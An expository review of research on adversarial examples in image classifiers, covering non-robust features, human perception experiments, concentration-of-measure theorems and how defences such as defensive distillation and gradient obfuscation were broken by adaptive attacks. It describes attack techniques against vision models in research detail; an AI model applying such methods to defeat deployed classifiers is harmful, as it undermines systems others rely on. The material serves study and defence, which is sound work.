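After training on the randomly relabelled images, the second network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. With the shifted labels it scored 43.7%, although none of its training labels matched what a person would see. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels.

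The shifted labels make the stronger test because the visible features point to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from the shapes of birds would label ordinary photographs of birds "cat". This is largely what happened when Ilyas and colleagues built the altered images with a robust network. The second network gave 5.8% of ordinary photographs the correct label and 65.5% the shifted one. When they built the images with an ordinary network, it gave 43.7% the correct label and 16.2% the shifted one. Those altered pixels must have carried information about real cats, and the second network mostly used that information instead of the visible bird.

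A classifier can therefore get much of its test accuracy from patterns people can't see. The experiment doesn't measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from them, because a network that can learn from a faint pattern when nothing else predicts the labels may rely on it less when the labels are correct.

Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as in the 2013 digit experiments. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar faint patterns, so a change to those patterns misleads them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these images.

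### The Distill discussion

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published other researchers' comments on the paper, along with a reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019).

Gabriel Goh was concerned that a small change to an image can carry traces of a visible feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels start out unrelated to the feature, but the attack pushes each image slightly towards its new label, and a network might learn from that weak link. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point for random labels. This effect can't explain the 43.7% result, because with shifted labels a visible feature still points firmly to the wrong class.

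Eric Wallace suggested that the second network was simply copying the first, and showed that networks can learn from other kinds of mislabelled data too. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was roughly their own explanation. They seem right that the second network can do well on real photographs only if what it copies is useful there.

Preetum Nakkiran's comment raised a stronger objection. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and a new network trained on them learned nothing that helped on real images. This showed that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny this, only to say that fixing the bugs would leave the non-robust features in place. The title of their paper suggests the broader claim, but their experiments support the narrower one.

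Seven years later, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their networks scored 62.0% after training on randomly relabelled images and 33.4% with shifted labels. When the images were altered in a way designed not to fool other copies of the network, the scores were 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how common bugs are in ordinary attacks. They checked whether each adversarial example that fooled a network also changed the average output of four copies trained from different random seeds. About 40% of the examples barely affected the copies when changes were limited to 3 brightness steps, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8. Bugs therefore seem to matter mostly for very small changes. The bugs the team built on purpose were also fragile. Random crops, small rotations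 and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of them, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong labels 95% of the time.

The robust dataset held up less well. A network trained on Crawford and colleagues' version of it was 42.2% accurate against changes of 3 brightness steps but only 2.0% accurate against 8, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They say that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone can't make a model robust. They instead attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt images, which the new network learned to use. In either case, nobody has yet produced a training set with only robust features.

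### Changes that no training image contains

Another explanation is that adversarial changes move an image off the "data manifold", the set of images that the process behind the data could produce. Nobody can check this for photographs, because nobody can say exactly which images a camera might take.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the problem by using computer-drawn curves. The task was to determine whether a curve crosses itself. A short list of numbers defines each curve, so the researchers could draw as many as they liked and calculate every correct label. They trained a network on 66 million images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet's training set, and it classified 98.75% of new images correctly. Most of its errors were on hard cases, such as curves that only just crossed.

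A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15 cut accuracy to 12.86%. The altered pictures were very hard to tell from the originals, and many of the mistakes were on curves that obviously crossed. An attack that could change only the numbers used to generate each curve, and so always produced another genuine curve, never got accuracy below 94.8%. This is good evidence that a huge training set doesn't prevent adversarial examples if it lacks the kind of change an attacker makes.

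Adding random noise to the training images also made the pixel attack over 90% less effective. Noise had hardly helped in the earlier digit experiments, but that noise was no larger than the attack. One of the curve networks was trained with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.08. Over 3,600 pixels, that gives an L2 size of about 4.8, or 32 times the attack's budget.

These accounts are mostly compatible because they explain different things. Non-robust features explain what many adversarial changes consist of and why they transfer. Near-linearity explains how a network can turn many faint patterns into a confident wrong answer. The off-manifold account explains why training doesn't correct the error, since the data almost never includes a picture with the shape of a bird and the faint patterns of a cat. Some failures, especially those caused by very small changes, are bugs specific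 to one network. The experiments rule out overfitting to a small training set as the cause of all the failures. They also rule out the idea that all the failures are random quirks that averaging would remove.

### Experiments on people

If adversarial changes contain information about real cats, people might respond to them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a brain, so the team relied on changes transferring from networks to people. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does, then optimised each change to fool all ten at once. The changes were large enough for people to see, at 32 or 40 brightness steps out of 255 depending on the condition.

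Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that cut short further processing. The viewer then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some pictures had the same change turned upside down, which degrades the image about as much but hardly affects networks. Most people made more mistakes with the adversarial version than with the control: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

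In another condition, both labels were wrong. The picture might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and the viewer had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups, people picked the targeted label more often than chance. Poor image quality can't explain this result, because it would not favour one wrong label over the other.

Researchers already disagreed about whether people and networks respond alike to stranger images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, the agreement was weak and may have come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. Agreement fell nearly to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and labels.

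In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) first report an experiment with the same design and number of participants as Elsayed and colleagues' study. Adversarial changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Their new experiments used much smaller changes, no time limit and nearly 400 participants each. In one of them, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. In some blocks of trials they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the version that looked more like the other class.

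People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points when averaged over changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps. They can't just have been picking the clearer image, because the same pair of pictures produced different answers to different questions.

With changes of only 2 steps, people's choices matched the attack's aim on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the changes. The effect on people is real but tiny, and it appeared only when they had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When they had to label a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

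### Robust networks and human categories

People mostly ignore adversarial changes. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether networks that resist these changes also sort images as people do, using four ImageNet networks with high robust accuracy.

The researchers used a program that turns lists of numbers into pictures, and searched for pictures to which two of the networks gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". The search produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

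The four networks agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The pictures were not simply ambiguous, since the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over all four networks had to be about 50%, because the two networks behind a picture always disagree and every human answer matches exactly one of them. But one network could have scored far above the others, and a simulated network with human-like categories would have reached about 86%.

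The result for 17 other robust networks is easier to interpret, because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust networks did not agree more closely with people.

The gap makes sense because adversarial training keeps a network's label fixed within a small distance of natural photographs, and these pictures were not near any. Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, so their study does not show whether adversarial training brings a network's categories somewhat closer to people's. They cite earlier work on small images in which people tended to agree with a robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed.

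### Whether people show that the failures are avoidable

People can recognise objects well without being misled by changes of a few brightness steps. If a change is too small for the eye to register, no choice of pixels will alter a person's answer, which proves that an accurate recogniser need not fail on changes that small. Veerabadran and colleagues list several likely reasons why people do better than networks, including richer experience, the use of vision for many tasks at once, and feedback connections in the brain. Networks given larger training sets, several tasks or feedback connections have become somewhat more robust.

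For larger changes the evidence is much weaker, because every attack tested on people so far was designed for networks, and none has been designed for a particular person. Elsayed and colleagues gave two explanations for why unhurried viewers resist their images. One is that feedback in the brain may make people more robust. The other is that people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but attacks designed for networks don't transfer well to brains and nobody knows how to build ones that would work. The target of an attack mattered for Reznik and colleagues' four networks, which agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures aimed at other networks but only about half the time on pictures aimed at themselves.

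## Mathematical results on when adversarial examples must exist

An attack shows only that a particular network fails, whereas a theorem can cover every classifier, though only for inputs that meet its assumptions. Since 2018, researchers have proved several such theorems about adversarial examples. Most rely on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure.

### Concentration of measure

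In a high-dimensional space, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the points within 0.05 of the equator's plane make up 5% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, they make up more than 99%. This is because a point's height above the equator is one of its 3,072 coordinates. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018.

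Suppose a classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole of a sphere of radius 1, and the cap covers 1% of the surface. In three dimensions, the cap starts at a height of 0.98 above the center, far from most points. In 3,072 dimensions, it starts at a height of about 0.04, so a typical point is only a short distance from an error. Rearranging the errors wouldn't increase this distance, because a cap is the shape that keeps them farthest from the other points.

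### Errors in noise and the half-space model

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied this idea to a photograph with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each pixel value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, as it is for a linear model. The errors then fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of the boundary.

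Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve. Setting this equal to μ gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise moves the image by about σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions, which is 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 in 3,072. A 1% error rate on random changes of size 5.54 therefore implies an error about 24 times closer to the image.

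The formula also fits the 2013 noise test. The adversarial changes to those digits had an average L2 size of about 1.6. If the boundary were flat and 1.6 away, noise with σ = 0.1 would cross it with probability Φ(−16), which is effectively zero.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then ran a gradient attack to find the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The fit is looser for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the label "miniature poodle" would appear at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found it at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024.

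The formula was less accurate for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the errors of one such network were farther away than the formula predicted. A digit-recognition network trained this way resisted small changes but labelled only 78.2% of images correctly in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

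For ordinary networks, adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as the networks' error rates on noisy images would suggest. This also counts against the 2013 view that failures lie in scattered pockets. When the researchers plotted flat slices through the space of images, an error found by adding noise and one found by an attack often lay in the same connected region, though not in every slice.

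### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Without the assumption of a flat boundary, something weaker is still provable. Let E be any set of errors, of any shape, that contains a share μ of the noisy copies of an image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

P( a noisy copy is within ε of E ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, so no other arrangement of errors with the same error rate keeps them farther from the noisy copies. Setting the right-hand side to ½ shows that if μ is below ½, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With an error rate of μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

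This holds for every classifier, regardless of its design or training. It also implies that, to resist every attack smaller than 1 on half of the noisy copies, a classifier would need an error rate in noise below Φ(−10), or about 10⁻²³, which is too low to confirm by testing random samples.

However, the inequality applies only to noisy images. The original photograph sits at the centre of the noise, where noisy copies almost never fall, and the inequality does not limit the distance from that photograph to the nearest error. Ordinary test error cannot be substituted for μ either, because clean photographs do not follow a bell curve around a single point. The theorem therefore allows a classifier with 1% test error to have errors near almost every clean photograph or near very few.

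Ford and colleagues also found that, for five networks, the distances from noisy images to the nearest errors were close to the theoretical maximum. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased these distances mainly by reducing errors on noisy images. These results don't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people recognize easily.

### A network that separates two spheres

Researchers can prove more about adversarial examples when they know the exact distribution of the clean inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task for this purpose in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. The inputs are random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier must predict which sphere each point is on.

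The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a gradient attack that moved each point only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changed. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Unlike the slivers in the earlier toy case, these errors arose through ordinary training.

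Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, with p at least ½ and below 1, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. The proof assumes only that the points are spread evenly over the sphere. On this task, test error limits robustness, so the only way to move the errors much farther away is to make them much rarer.

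A simpler network shows how such errors arise. It computes a weighted sum of squared coordinates, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², and checks whether the sum exceeds 1. It makes no errors if every weight is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range. For a random point, the weights that were too high and too low balanced out, and the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. An attacker can cause an error by moving a point towards the coordinates with the worst weights, so that the other weights no longer balance them.

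With unlimited training points, the same network learned 500 correct weights and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that needs only a modest amount of data to be nearly perfect on this task, even under attack. So adversarial examples are not inevitable even on the spheres, because the bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors.

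### How much data robustness needs

Learning perfect weights took more data than reaching a nearly perfect score. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, for a simple task with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. One cloud is centred on an unknown vector θ and the other on −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4).

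A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To resist L∞ changes of size ε, for ε up to ¼, the number of examples n must satisfy, roughly,

c ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method of any kind does much better than guessing under attack. For a fixed ε, the requirement grows almost as fast as √d, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for AlexNet's input. These figures show how fast the requirement grows and are not numbers of examples, because the constants are unknown.

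The reason is that weights learned from one example are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels out on a random input but not under attack, as in the earlier linear examples. Averaging over more examples reduces it. The proof also shows that a single change per class defeats all learning methods trained on the same examples, so adversarial examples transfer between methods even in this simple model.

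The result depends heavily on the data. In a second model, every pixel is either −1 or +1. Rounding each pixel to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too, although a linear classifier still needs more. Images of digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer helped networks learn to classify them robustly from fewer examples. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

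Experiments on photographs fit with a data shortage. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all of its training images but only 47% of test images, while its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%. On a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. But more data isn't enough by itself, as the network trained on 66 million pictures of curves showed.

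### How many parameters robustness needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about the size of the model. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples of d values each. If it fits them closely enough, its Lipschitz constant L, the most it can amplify any change, satisfies

L ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but its constant is at least about √d. Keeping the constant small takes about nd parameters, or d times as many.

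The proof first considers a single function with a small Lipschitz constant L. Concentration of measure makes this function nearly constant over random d-dimensional inputs, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L².

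The theorem has three main assumptions. The inputs must be concentrated the way points on a sphere are, or be a mixture of groups that are. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than the noise should allow. The parameters must be limited in size and affect the output smoothly.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when networks trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called the discussion behind this estimate highly speculative. The estimate depends on a guess about how many dimensions photographs effectively have, and a different guess could change it by orders of magnitude. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without the concentration assumption, about n parameters may be enough.

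Even if the assumptions hold, size is necessary for a small Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee one, so a large model may still amplify changes greatly. Shalizi's objection to the AlexNet analysis also applies, since a large constant doesn't prove that there are errors near real images.

### Random convolutional networks

Proofs about neural networks, rather than about data, mostly concern networks with random weights. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step on a fixed input changes the label such a network gives it. If most of the input's N values are not close to zero, the L2 norm of the change is at most a constant times the input's L2 norm divided by √N. For an input with as many values as AlexNet's, this limit is the constant times 1/388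 of the input's norm.

The argument needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The network's output, whose sign determines the label, is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient at the input has a length of at least C.
3. The gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. The proof that one large step also works is more technical.

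The theorem assumes two classes, a fixed number of layers, and layers that do not widen too much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function, so it does not cover networks that use ReLU, the common function that sets negative values to zero. The earlier paper *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) allowed ReLU and layers of any width, but it guaranteed an adversarial example only within a larger distance of the input, and its proof did not show how to find one.

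"Most" in the 2026 title means most random choices of weights, drawn from the distribution that engineers commonly use at the start of training. An untrained network's labels are arbitrary, and the theorem shows that they are easy to change. It doesn't show that an accurate classifier must fail, because training could in principle remove the weakness.

### Whether the theorems apply to photographs

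Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, came closer to real images by allowing any distribution of pixel values between 0 and 1 that has a limited density. Let U be the highest density of a class, where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over all possible ones. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of all possible images, the share of the class that is misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different label is at least

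1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. But images from a class with U = 1 look like television static, and real classes are far less spread out. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image stayed within half of its range, U would be 2^784, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 9.3, a third of the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

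The number of pixels doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be, either. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging images of digits by copying each pixel leaves the best possible robustness unchanged, relative to the size of the image. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than networks trained on enlarged digits with about as many pixel values, probably because photographs vary in more complicated ways. The researchers concluded that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

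In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a smooth function turns a list of d random numbers into each image. If the function amplifies changes by at most a factor of L, and a classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class, then over 80% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image it labels differently. That distance is tiny when d is large and L is small. Human vision is an obvious objection to a bound that covers every classifier, because it seems to resist such small changes.

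Fawzi and colleagues recognised that their bound would apply to people too, so either small changes can fool people or no such function produces natural images. Schmidt and colleagues objected that a bound which treats people and networks alike misses the main puzzle, which is that people can easily recognise the images that fool networks. The objection seems right, because changes too small to see don't fool people. Any theorem that rules out robustness to such changes for every recogniser must therefore make a false assumption about photographs. The objection doesn't apply to results about limited data or random weights, because those results don't cover every possible recogniser.

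Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that contained 1% of the MNIST digits but was far from the rest. They found a half-space at an average distance of 6.59, whereas the errors of an ordinary network with 0.7% test error were at an average distance of 1.3. A classifier could therefore be about as accurate as this network but much more robust.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for estimating concentration, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved on it in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They found a half-space that contained about 5% of CIFAR-10 images, with only 6.3% of images inside it or within 8 brightness steps of it. A classifier that made all its errors in that half-space would be about 93.7% robust. The 2019 study had already found a large gap between such limits and the robustness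 of the best trained networks.

These estimates show that a robust classifier could exist, but not that anyone could train it, because constructing it requires knowing the correct label of every image. They also allow the errors to fall on any images, whereas real classifiers tend to make errors on images whose labels are uncertain. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) required the errors to fall on such images and found lower limits on robustness in every setting.

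Concentration in the images is thus unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes the failures to the sets of inputs that networks assign to each class, which it says have far too many dimensions. If so, robustness would require networks that sort inputs into classes differently, and the geometry of photographs does not rule out such networks.

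## Attack trials against defended classifiers

The geometry of photographs allows robust classifiers to exist, and many researchers have tried to build one. They usually tested a defence by running known attacks on it and reporting how often the attacks failed. This repeated the earlier mistake of relying too much on test accuracy. A high score against known attacks was weak evidence about attacks that nobody had tried, just as a high test score had been weak evidence about inputs near the test images.

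### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that looked extremely strong. It adjusts the last step of a network, which turns the score zᵢ for each class into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The constant T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Higher values make the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps:

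1. Train a network with T set to a high value, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image. An image of a seven might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities, with the same T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

Distillation cut the success rate of an attack that changes only a few pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% against a digit network, and from 87.89% to 5.11% against a CIFAR-10 network. Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother.

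In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks had failed because of rounding. Training with T = 100 divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times as large. At T = 1 the scores are no longer divided, so a correct class that used to lead by 5 now leads by 500, and the runner-up's probability is about e^(−500), or 10^(−217). A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. Attacks that follow the gradient then stop at once, as they had on the near-certain malware detectors of 2013, even though the network's errors are still there.

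Carlini and Wagner's own attack works on the scores instead of the probabilities. To make the network output a chosen wrong label t, it minimises the size of the change plus a constant times

max( largest score among the other classes − score of t, −κ )

This quantity falls as t catches up with the leading class, and it doesn't flatten out when the network is nearly certain. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by a wider margin.

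The attack succeeded on every image it tried against distilled networks, under three different distance measures. On digits, it had to change 19 pixels on average, compared with 16 for an ordinary network. Under the older attack, distillation had appeared to multiply that number by about nine. Distillation did give slight protection. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average L2 distance from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still under three brightness steps per value.

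The effect of temperature shows most clearly that distillation had disabled the older attack but left the network almost as easy to fool. As the temperature T rose from 1 to 5 to 100, the older attack's success rate on digits fell from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. Temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest error the new attack found.

### Obfuscated gradients

Later defences often failed for similar reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It excluded two others that came with proofs. All nine were claimed to be robust in the "white-box" setting, where the attacker knows the network and the defence in full. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for designs that deprive an attacker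 of useful slopes. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

They distinguish three ways in which this happens, and they have a remedy for each:

| Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step in the network has no slope, or a misleading one | Run the step normally, but compute the slope from a smooth substitute |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence makes random choices for each input | Average the gradient over many random choices |
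| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence repeats a computation many times | Rewrite the problem so that the attacker can skip the repetition |

Thermometer encoding is an example of the first problem. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, or 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with smooth ramps when calculating slopes, and accuracy fell to 0%, or 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gave 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to attack.

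Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers dismissed attacking over a larger range of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over those choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Some test results are suspicious because an effective attack is unlikely to produce them. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well as attacks from outside. A larger perturbation budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so success should not level off as the budget grows. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should succeed on every image, since the attacker can replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding failed the first check in its designers' own experiments, where adversarial examples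 made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

### Attacks adapted to each defence

The lesson was to test each defence with an attack designed for it, known as an adaptive attack. Almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although almost all of these had withstood adaptive attacks by their designers. The thirteen aren't a random sample, because the team chose them to illustrate different ideas, but it chose them before knowing the results and reported all thirteen results.

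One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, destroys gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Its designers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained network, but their attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and followed gradients that were valid only very close to each point. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

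A second defence tried to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. It added random noise to each input and rejected the input if the class scores shifted too much. Its designers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Existing attacks were easy to catch because their images had either barely crossed the boundary between classes or received abnormally confident labels. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until the network gave both the same scores. The detector caught 17% of these images in one version and 10% in another. After they refined the attack, it caught none, a lower rate than its false alarms on ordinary images.

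The attacks needed no new techniques. Designers had often tested their defences with an attack tailored to somebody else's, or with one that optimised a quantity that didn't correspond to the attack's success. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### How much a failed attack proves

A simple calculation shows why these evaluations were so misleading. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an image has an error within the perturbation budget, and that an attack finds such an error, if there is one, with probability s. If the attack fails, the chance that an error exists becomes

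0.9(1 − s) / ( 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1 )

If s is 99%, this is about 8%, so a failed attack is strong evidence that the image is safe. If s is 10%, it is 89%, and a failed attack is almost no evidence of safety.

Nobody knows s, the probability that an attack finds an error when one exists, for a new defence. An attack's record against undefended networks is a poor guide, because a defence can lower s without removing any errors, as defensive distillation did. Repeating the attack doesn't help much either, because its failures are not independent. An attack that stops on a flat gradient will probably stop there again. Trying different kinds of attack provides better evidence, since a defence that blocks one may not block another.

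### Adversarial training

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, the strongest was the version of adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues. It chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker tries to find the allowed change δ that maximizes the loss L (the inner maximum), and the trainer tries to minimize that worst-case loss on average (the outer minimum). Solving both problems exactly would give a guarantee, because no allowed change can alter the label if the worst-case loss is small enough.

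Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps instead of the single large one in the fast gradient sign method. For CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value, and training went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
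3. Compute the slope of the loss for every pixel value. Raise the value by 2 if its slope is positive, and lower it by 2 if it is negative.
4. Return any value that is now more than 8 away from the original to the edge of that range. This is the "projection".
5. Do steps 3 and 4 seven times in all.
6. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

A value that started at 100, for example, may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the slope stays positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

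Step 6 needs justification because changing the parameters also changes which δ is worst. A theorem by John Danskin shows that for smooth functions the trainer can ignore this and use the gradient at the worst δ. Real networks aren't smooth and the search finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 56.1% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method, and 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of projected gradient descent. It gained robustness but lost some accuracy on unaltered images. Athalye and colleagues also attacked the network and could not refute the claim of robustness.

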